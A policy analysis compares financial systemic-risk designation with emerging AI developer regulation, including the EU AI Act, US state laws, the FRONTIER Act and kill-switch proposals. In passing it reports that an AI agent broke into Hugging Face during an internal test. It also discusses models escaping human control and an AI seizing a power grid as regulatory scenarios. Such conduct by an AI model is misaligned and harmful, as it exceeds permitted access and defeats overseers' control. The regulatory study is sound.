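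Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of one man, Bill Hwang. It made large bets on a few companies through swaps, contracts under which banks held the shares and passed the gains and losses to Archegos. Its capital grew from about $1.5 billion to more than $35 billion in a year, and its positions were several times larger. When some of the shares fell, it could not pay its banks, which lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

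Archegos would have been eligible for designation, since its business was entirely financial. But it would have been a weak candidate under any version of the guidance, because the banks absorbed the losses and markets kept working. Archegos also grew in less time than the Council took to designate MetLife. The losses did, however, weaken Credit Suisse, which the Swiss authorities rescued in 2023 by arranging its sale.

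Each bank knew its own contracts with Archegos, but no bank or regulator knew the total. Dealers began reporting such swaps to central databases in November 2021, and British and American regulators fined Credit Suisse in 2023 for managing the risk badly. The SEC also proposed making large swap positions public but did not adopt the rule. These remedies deal with the banks and the contracts, where the problem was, but they are not evidence that regulators could now spot a similar case in time.

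#### Nonbank mortgage servicers, 2024

Mortgage servicers collect borrowers' payments and pass them on to investors. When borrowers stop paying, the servicer often has to pay the investors anyway and wait for reimbursement. Many of the largest servicers are not banks, have no deposits, and depend on short-term credit from banks that can withdraw it in bad times. The Council reported in May 2024 that nonbanks held the servicing rights to more than half of US mortgage balances in 2022.

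This was the Council's best opportunity to designate firms since 2018. There were a few large, identifiable firms, and no federal agency supervised their overall safety the way the Federal Reserve supervises a bank holding company. The 2023 guidance was in force, so the Council did not have to try anything else first. It nevertheless issued recommendations instead, asking state regulators to strengthen their standards and Congress to give more authority to two federal housing bodies, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and Ginnie Mae. It also proposed an industry-financed fund to keep servicing going if a company failed.

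There was a reasonable case for that choice, since a wave of defaults would hit every servicer at once and stricter rules for the largest might push business towards smaller, weaker ones. But the recommendations have achieved little. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2025 that Congress had not acted on any of the legislative recommendations the Council had made since its creation. Servicers are therefore the strongest example for those who say that the activities-first approach fails when no agency has the power to act. They also show that the Council may decide not to designate firms even when it is free to do so.

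#### Private credit, 2025 and 2026

Private credit means loans that investment funds, not banks, make directly to companies. The bankruptcies of the car lender Tricolor and the car parts maker First Brands in September 2025 drew attention to lending outside the public markets. Both involved allegations that the company had pledged the same collateral more than once, and both caused losses at banks as well as funds. Neither firm was large enough to threaten the financial system. Some private credit funds sold to individuals hold loans that take years to repay but limit total withdrawals to about 5 percent of the fund each quarter. In early 2026, withdrawal requests at several of these funds exceeded the limit, and investors had to wait.

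An insurer that belongs to a private credit group is a better candidate for designation than a fund manager. A fund manager has a small balance sheet, the same difficulty that arose with asset managers in 2014, and withdrawal limits make a rapid run on a fund less likely. The insurer owes money to policyholders, it may hold many of the group's loans, and a state commissioner may not see the whole group. The distress ground would apply to it much as it did to MetLife.

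The Council has not proposed to designate any firm in the private credit market. In December 2025 its chair, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, announced that it would work with agencies on areas where regulation holds back growth, according to ICI, which welcomed the change. In American Banker's *The need for nonbank regulation is a consensus issue for the Fed*, the analyst Karen Petrou argues that stricter bank regulation moves systemic risk elsewhere along with the business, and that policymakers have done little but talk about it since 2008. Private credit fits her description, since it has grown partly because banks withdrew from riskier lending. Losses so far have been modest. A severe recession would be a much better test of whether the funds, their lenders and the insurers behind them can absorb larger ones.

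## Laws and proposals that single out AI developers or models, 2024 to 2026

The Council chose not to designate the large mortgage servicers, although the law allowed it to. An AI developer would almost certainly be ineligible for designation. Lawmakers who want extra supervision of the most advanced AI have therefore had to write new criteria for applying it, and most have preferred a fixed numerical threshold to an official's decision about a named firm.

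### Whether the Council could designate an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use their models. The Dodd-Frank Act does not count selling software as a financial activity, so both companies fall far short of the 85 percent test. If one of them set up a large lending company, the Council could consider that subsidiary, as it did with GE Capital, but not the parent. The Act's clause on evasion would not bring the parent under the Council's authority either, because it covers only a company's financial activities.

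The Council's monitoring power is wider, because section 112 requires it to identify risks to financial stability that could arise "outside the financial services marketplace" as well as inside it. It could therefore study what would happen if many banks relied on one AI model and the model failed or misbehaved. It could then urge bank supervisors to limit that reliance, or ask Congress for new powers over the developer, but it could not itself place the developer under supervision.

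So far the Council has mostly treated AI as something that financial firms use and that affects markets. At its meeting on 15 July 2026, Treasury staff reported on the work of the Council's Artificial Intelligence Working Group and on four roundtables with industry, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The staff's quarterly review of financial stability also covered AI's effect on labour and capital markets. The published account of the meeting does not mention supervising AI developers.

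British and European regulators can oversee technology companies that supply financial firms. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the services it provides to financial firms. In January 2026, a year after the regime began, a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any company.

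The EU has gone further under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. The European banking, insurance and securities authorities designate a supplier after considering how many important financial firms depend on it and how hard it would be to replace. The supplier has six weeks to respond before the decision. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 is mainly an AI developer, although Google and Microsoft do develop AI models.

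These regimes resemble the Council's critical service channel more than its case for designating the insurers, because a regulator has to consider only an outage at the supplier, not a run on it. But the rules protect the supplier's financial customers, so they would do little about an AI model that helped someone build a weapon.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and can be built into other companies' products. Its strictest rules for these models are extra duties that apply to individual models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security.

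A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. (An operation is one arithmetic step, and 10^25 is 1 followed by 25 zeros.) The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

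The developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. For example, a company might use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model almost entirely on weather and ocean data. If the model is poor at coding and chemistry, the company could send test results showing that it is far behind the leading models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

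The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It considers criteria that include the model's size, data, test results and number of users. Another criterion is the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The criteria have no weights, much like the eleven factors in section 113, but here they matter only for models below the compute threshold.

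Once a model is in the class, its developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, in addition to those for all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

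A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, giving new, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. This is a more definite way out than Dodd-Frank offers, although the Commission only has to consider the request. The definition of high-impact capabilities could also help a developer leave the class, because a model that was among the best in 2025 may be ordinary two years later. The compute threshold stays the same unless the Commission amends it. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the class.

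### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its duties on firms. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

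New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two numbers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The Act also sets up an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, the agency that regulated MetLife's largest insurer and opposed MetLife's designation.

Illinois followed with SB 315. Its legislature had passed the bill by the time a federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

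Utah came close to adopting the same thresholds. Its HB 286 covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most of its duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, although its sponsor was a Republican, and the bill died in the Senate.

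A developer can work out from its computing records and accounts whether it meets the thresholds in California, New York or Utah, and no official has to judge the company individually. An insurer could likewise check itself against the Council's 2012 screen, but meeting that screen only started a review, whereas meeting the state thresholds is enough to create the duties.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules. The bill has three tiers of coverage, each with all the duties of the tier below.

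| Tier | Which companies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
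| Very large | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over 36 months | Retain a federally licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

Auditors check whether large developers have followed their own frameworks, while assessors judge whether very large developers' frameworks and controls are good enough. To meet the standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Assessors must report at least every six months and also cover models that a company uses only internally.

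A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few behaviours by the model, such as helping with a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The sponsors quantified the severity of harm, which the Council has never done for "significant" or "severe" damage to the economy.

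#### Moving between tiers

Larkspur, a hypothetical developer, has trained a model above the compute threshold. Over the past three years it has earned $4.7 billion and spent $9.5 billion on AI development, so it is in the large tier. Three months later, its 36-month totals are $5.6 billion and $10.8 billion, which cross both dollar thresholds and move it into the very large tier. It then has to retain a licensed assessor within 90 days or within a year of the first assessor becoming available, whichever is later.

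Larkspur couldn't move back down as easily as Calder Life, the invented insurer that could leave the Council's first screen by refinancing $1.5 billion of its debt. The bill counts three years of revenue and spending, including those of affiliates, so a single lean quarter would make little difference. Spending on security and safety testing also counts towards the total, which creates a slightly odd incentive to spend less on them, though probably a weak one given the cost of computing.

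A company that stays in business apparently cannot leave the lowest tier unless the Under Secretary raises the compute threshold, because the definition covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. In practice, a company that stopped releasing models would have few obligations left.

The bill's lowest tier has no revenue test. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors' earlier draft relied on revenue alone, which would have let a lab with plenty of investors and no sales train frontier models without any duties. The current bill narrows that gap, but its higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. A lab with almost no revenue would therefore stay in the lowest tier, and owe no framework or audit, even if it had spent $10 billion and developed a very capable model. The post estimates that about five companies would be in the top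 tier.

The Under Secretary would have to review all these thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. This protects smaller companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. But if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to account for such efficiency gains and to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, which raising thresholds cannot always achieve. The bill also gives no official the power to add a particular company to a tier.

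#### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary stop or restrict a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This part does depend on an official's decision. It would apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, and an order would name the model.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decided in writing that there was no time. Suppose the Secretary serves an order on Larkspur on 1 March:

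- By 11 March, Larkspur can ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.
- By 10 April, if Larkspur asked on the last day, the Secretary must decide.
- On 15 April, after 45 days, the provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one.
- A final order issued that day would lapse on 14 July, after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

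Until the Secretary made the order final, Larkspur could argue that the law itself was unconstitutional but could not ask a court to review the order's merits. Once the order was final, Larkspur could sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which would decide whether the order was arbitrary and capricious. Judge Collyer applied the same test in the same court to MetLife's designation, and she ruled more than fourteen months after MetLife sued. A 90-day order could well lapse before the court ruled, even though the bill directs the court to act quickly.

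Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe a fix, if one exists. The Secretary would have to lift the order once Larkspur met the criteria or the danger passed, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Designated firms had no such published route out of designation in 2013. The order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so Larkspur could not avoid the order by making a small change. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to prison.

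No federal official other than the Secretary, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under this section, and a developer could sue to block an attempt. The section would not obviously stop the government from restricting a model for other reasons, such as keeping it away from foreign users.

#### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no further action by early September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the floor in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

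The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Rep. Lori Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this provision. Trahan's new outline, published on 19 November, would override only weaker state laws. The revision would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to Politico.

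As of early December 2026, the bill has not become law. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee that has the bill (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for frontier safety rules but thinks that divided government leaves their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

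### Action without a designation law

In the summer of 2026 the US government restricted a single developer's model without a law like the FRONTIER Act. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

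Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, calls this approach improvised. It had the advantage of speed, since the Commerce Department acted on a new model at once, while the Council took seventeen months to designate MetLife. But a negotiated end leaves no published criteria for the next company to follow and no ruling on whether the government had good reasons. Export controls are meant to govern who abroad may receive a product, so they are poorly suited to the task if officials are mainly worried about what a model might do at home.

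### A shutdown power and Anthropic's draft

On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require covered companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

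Lieu's trigger covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The cost test would become easier to avoid as computing got cheaper, because the same training run would cost less.

The revenue test also excludes a new system that has not yet earned anything, however capable it is. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered that breach. The breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, and the bill covers systems offered to others and incidents outside structured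 testing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and incident reports would also cover internal use.

In October 2026, Anthropic presented lawmakers with a draft bill that uses much the same measure of harm as the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, the government could block the release of a model if it found an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, which relies on Politico for these details, adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

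The draft would also require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators regular access. Anthropic would be subject to its own proposal, which is some evidence of its sincerity. Still, a company operating at that scale can usually afford to comply more easily than a new competitor can, and any developer has an interest in where the threshold is set.

### Proposals modelled on financial supervision

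Some proposals copy institutions from finance more directly. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by its members, that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under SEC supervision. Developers would submit new models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

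A few days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The new body would report to the SEC. Bessent did not propose giving the job to the Council, which he chairs. Thomas, who had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, rejects that option and calls committees of several agencies, such as the Council, "cumbersome".

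#### Who would have to join

Thomas would make membership compulsory for any company maintaining a model trained with 10^26 or more operations, a threshold he says only a handful of models now meet. He would also allow case-by-case designation of companies "plainly structured to evade the rules", a power close to the evasion clause in Dodd-Frank. He would have the government supervisor, not the members, control the threshold, because existing members would gain from setting it to suit themselves. Over time, he wants the supervisor to replace the compute threshold with a test of what models can do.

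Member companies would elect some of the body's board, but most directors would be independent. Staff would audit developers and test models, including those for internal use. A developer could appeal a finding to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. Thomas does not describe how a company would leave, but under his definition it would presumably have to stop maintaining its large models.

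His main argument for a private body is that a president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so no agency can promise steady supervision. A board whose members could be removed only by fellow members would be better protected. That would address the kind of reversal in the Council's guidance, or at least move the decision away from the White House. But the supervisor would have to approve every rule and could write its own if the body failed to act, so a new administration could still change a great deal.

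The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that tests of advanced models would produce findings that are national security assets, making the body that holds them an obvious target for spies. FINRA never had to solve this problem. The article also compares developers paying for their own oversight with bond issuers paying credit-rating agencies, an arrangement that damaged trust in the agencies in 2008. It proposes using industry money for shared testing equipment but not for setting the standards.

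#### Supervisors inside the company

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, prefers an approach based on bank supervision. The Federal Reserve and other regulators keep teams inside the largest banks, where they read internal documents, meet managers and can order changes. Hughes wants a government agency to do the same at every frontier developer, starting when the developer designs a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already promised outside experts offices, computers and near-complete access at his company, citing bank supervision as a precedent.

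Hughes would also adapt the Federal Reserve's yearly stress test of large banks. He would give developers a scenario they had not seen, such as an AI system taking control of a power grid or a payment network, and make them show that staff could override it or shut it down. That is more concrete than auditing a written framework. But the Federal Reserve can draw on decades of data to model how a recession would affect a bank's loans and capital, and nobody has comparable data on AI systems taking control of a grid.

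Hughes concedes that bank supervisors have sometimes found problems and not acted, and that they can grow too close to the banks they supervise. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency limits a lead examiner to five years at one bank, and Hughes suggests a three-year limit for AI. His plan covers only "frontier" developers but proposes no numerical threshold, so somebody would have to decide which companies qualify.

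He criticises the FRONTIER Act for letting very large developers choose and hire their own assessors. The sponsors foresaw this conflict of interest, so the Under Secretary would license assessors, check their independence, and revoke the licence of any assessor whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless the assessor had identified the failure and the developer had ignored its advice. These safeguards would help, but an assessor with five possible clients would still have a strong reason to avoid losing one.

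Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also thinks private audits are too weak and wants a government agency to review the most advanced models, according to a Washington Examiner report cited by the opinion newsletter amuse on X. The newsletter instead warns that if only a few assessors can do the work, a developer may wait months for a verdict and struggle to learn why it failed. The bill would have congressional auditors study the assessor market every year, which might reveal a shortage but would not fix it.

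### How the triggers compare

| Scheme | Unit | What triggers it | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | Rebuttal; for designated models, reassessment after six months |
| California and New York laws | Firm | A model above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Lower revenue ends the heavier duties |
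| FRONTIER Act, tiers | Firm | A model above 10^26 operations; more duties for revenue and spending over 36 months | Lower totals end the heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Model | The Commerce Secretary's decision | Lapses after 45 or 90 days unless followed by a further order; earlier if the developer meets stated criteria |
| AI Kill Switch Act | System and its operator | Training cost above $100 million and yearly revenue of at least $500 million | Lower revenue |
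| Thomas's self-regulatory body | Firm | A model of 10^26 operations or more, or case-by-case designation for evasion | None described |

The EU classifies a model but puts the duties on the company that provides it, while the American laws classify a company because of a model it has trained. This difference matters mainly when a company has several models. In the EU, only the models in the class bring extra duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's framework must cover all of its frontier models, and the size of the rest of its business affects how strictly the law treats those models.

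The gap between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds has a larger effect. Suppose Larkspur trains a new model with 6 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that the model carries systemic risk, but it would not make Larkspur a frontier developer in the United States. If Larkspur then used another 5 × 10^25 operations to improve the model by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. That would exceed the US threshold too, because the FRONTIER Act counts later training as well as the first run.

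It is less clear who meets the threshold when one developer trains a model and another trains it further. Some developers release their models' "weights", the numbers that make up a finished model, which lets anyone adapt it. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in a developer's changes to "a preceding foundation model". Read broadly, that might make a small company a frontier developer if it slightly adjusts a very large open model. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

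All the compute thresholds measure the effort put into a model rather than how dangerous it is, as Thomas concedes about his own. They are popular largely because a developer knows the figure before it finishes training, and an official can check it without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. A test of capabilities would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but the Council on Foreign Relations article describes the science of testing frontier models as unsettled. Revenue and spending are even less direct measures of danger. They mainly show which companies can afford to comply, which was part of their appeal to the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to investment would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

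## What the record suggests for designating AI developers

Most of the laws and bills that single out AI developers apply automatically once a company crosses a numerical threshold. Some writers propose that officials also designate individual companies. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes the status of "Systemically Important AI Institution" for laboratories whose failure or compromise would have wide consequences because of what their models can do, how much computing power they control or how many businesses depend on them. Testing, audit and security requirements would grow with a laboratory's overall footprint. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also suggests obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance.

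Both proposals borrow from the international regime for the largest banks. Those banks already had supervisors, and regulators had long experience measuring their risks. American AI developers have no federal supervisor, and there is no agreed way to measure the danger they pose, so the insurers the Council designated are a closer precedent. Mehta mentions the Council mainly to point out that its approach has changed with the party in power.

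### Firm or model

Anyone writing a designation law for AI has to decide whether it should apply to companies or to models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a detailed case for companies. It argues that regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but that they supervise banks as a whole because a lapse inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. It considers AI developers more like banks than drug makers, because people keep finding new ways to attack widely used models and because a developer may use one flawed model to build or guard its others.

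They add that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a capable agent with little knowledge of biology and a weaker model with a lot, which could be more dangerous together than either is alone. Kress and colleagues make a similar argument about financial firms, which fail as a whole.

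It can also be hard to say what counts as a new model, since developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. The companies' own documents show the confusion. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both replaced their "model cards" with "system cards", while Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filters in the product. If a rule applied to companies instead of models, Ball and Ramakrishnan write, a developer could report at regular intervals on everything it is building. As an example, they suggest the rule could cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to spend that much in the current one.

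*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) replies that rules for companies work badly when responsibility is scattered, as happens when a developer publishes a model's weights and other people modify them. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly agree. They accept that supervising the largest developers would not be enough if small ones could build very dangerous models, and they say they have no very good answer for the rest.

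Some weaknesses are also common to much of the industry. Mehta's example is a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, which may work on similar systems at several laboratories. Designating one laboratory would leave the weakness in place at the others. In finance, this was the main argument for an activities-based approach.

The company is therefore a better unit to designate than the model for security, staffing and internal use of models, while shared weaknesses need rules that apply to every developer. The California and New York laws already combine the two units, since training a model triggers duties for the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step.

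### How long designation takes

The Council was slow, and new AI models appear much faster than insurers change. Mehta puts AI capability cycles at "weeks to quarters". At the slow end of that range, a developer releases a major model every three months:

| Period | Dates | Days | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act to first designations | 21 July 2010 to 8 July 2013 | 1,083 | 11 |
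| First notice to MetLife, to proposed designation | 16 July 2013 to 4 September 2014 | 415 | 4 |
| Proposed to final designation of MetLife | 4 September to 18 December 2014 | 105 | 1 |
| MetLife's lawsuit to the ruling | 13 January 2015 to 30 March 2016 | 442 | 4 |

MetLife waited 520 days from first notice to final decision, long enough for an AI developer to release five new models. A case built on one model's test results would be out of date before the vote. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how quickly the basis for such a case can change. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that relied on training compute. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved mainly by spending more computing on each answer, and most of OpenAI's rivals soon copied the approach.

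The comparison with release dates is somewhat unfair, though, because the AI council would designate a company, and a developer's spending, security and management change more slowly than its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a first screening could take days. *Don't put SIFI designations on the back burner*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the slow process is useful in itself, because officials keep studying firms from year to year even when they designate none.

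In June 2026, the government held back new Anthropic and OpenAI models, showing that it can act quickly without any formal process. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A law could let officials take a year to designate a company while using short, temporary orders for a dangerous model, much as the FRONTIER Act separates its tiers from its emergency orders.

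### Holding an agency to its own criteria

The Council lost to MetLife partly because it had published a test and then not applied it. The Council had called the document "guidance", but Collyer treated it as a formal rule because the Council had taken public comments on it. She added that the Council would have had to explain a change even to an informal rule.

An AI council could easily repeat the mistake by announcing that it will judge developers' safeguards by independent tests and then designating a developer that no independent tester has examined. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, outside testers now get access to frontier models only if the company agrees, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A developer could refuse access and later argue in court that the council lacked the evidence it had promised to consider. To prevent this, the council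 would need either the legal power to demand access or a published rule on what it will assume about a developer that refuses.

This lesson may encourage agencies to publish as little as possible, since an agency can't break criteria it has never announced. The restrictions of June 2026 may be an example, since ARI describes the administration as holding back models on "unspecified criteria". Vague criteria may also deter risk-taking, as Schwarcz and Zaring argued about finance. But a developer that doesn't know what worries the government can't fix the problem. And an agency without published criteria would still have to give a court its reasons and explain why it treated two similar companies differently.

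### Estimating what has never happened

Collyer faulted the Council for ignoring MetLife's vulnerability and the cost of designation, and the Council's 2026 proposal would require estimates of both. The Council had some history to draw on for insurers, since several had failed in the 1990s and AIG had nearly failed in 2008. But no AI developer is publicly known to have caused the kind of catastrophe the FRONTIER Act defines.

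*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) points out that insurers would struggle to price AI risks for the same reason. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that the tests are weak because models soon reach the top score, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate describes a system that may change the following week.

Mehta offers partial substitutes for a probability. One measure, "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies the computing used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how widely it reaches, each relative to the highest level in the industry. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and scored 0.5 and 0.2 comes to 2 × 10^25. If its developer cut its reach score to 0.02, the figure would fall to 2 × 10^24.

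Another measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking a model to find its flaws, weighted by their independence and their access to the model. If the experts are fully independent, 1,000 hours with ordinary public access count as 200, and 400 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 400.

The first measure estimates how much damage is possible and the second estimates how little anyone knows about the model, but neither estimates how likely the damage is. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and concedes that the scheme could look more rigorous than the underlying estimates justify.

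The AI council could more easily meet the demand for a likelihood estimate by asking how likely a disaster would have to be for supervision to pay off. Suppose supervising a developer costs $200 million a year, the disaster would cost $50 billion, and supervision would halve its probability. Supervision breaks even if the yearly chance of disaster without it is 0.8 percent, because half of 0.8 percent of $50 billion is $200 million. Council members would then only have to decide whether the yearly chance is more or less than 1 in 125. They might still disagree widely, but a court could follow their reasoning, and the MetLife ruling does not clearly require more precision.

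More data will also come from the California and New York laws, which require developers to report serious safety incidents. These reports should eventually show how often developers lose control of their systems in small ways.

### Guidance that changes and numbers that age

The Council has rewritten its guidance, or proposed to, under each new administration since 2017, and these changes depend heavily on appointments. It adopted the 2023 version unanimously, and in March 2026, with different members, it voted unanimously to propose replacing that version (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

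Congress's asset threshold for large bank holding companies lasted longer, from 2010 until 2018. But thresholds go out of date faster in AI than in banking, and a compute threshold can include too many models and still miss capable ones. In 2025 *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* noted that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would class many of the language models then on the market as systemically risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047 but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

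Counting the operations is also getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include:

- the computing it used to generate artificial training data;
- training runs that crashed and had to restart;
- computing that a model uses after release, if it keeps learning from its work.

Two states with the same number could answer differently, so a model might be covered in one and not in the other.

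Regular updating is the obvious remedy, but an official who can change the threshold can also change it for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act limits that danger by allowing only increases. Another option is a moving threshold, such as one-tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run used 5 × 10^27 operations, the rule would cover models above 5 × 10^26, including one trained with 8 × 10^26. If a rival trained a model with 2 × 10^28 operations a year later, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^27. The 8 × 10^26 model would no longer be covered, although it would be just as capable of helping an attacker. A moving threshold therefore suits a law about the newest dangers better than one about dangerous abilities that spread.

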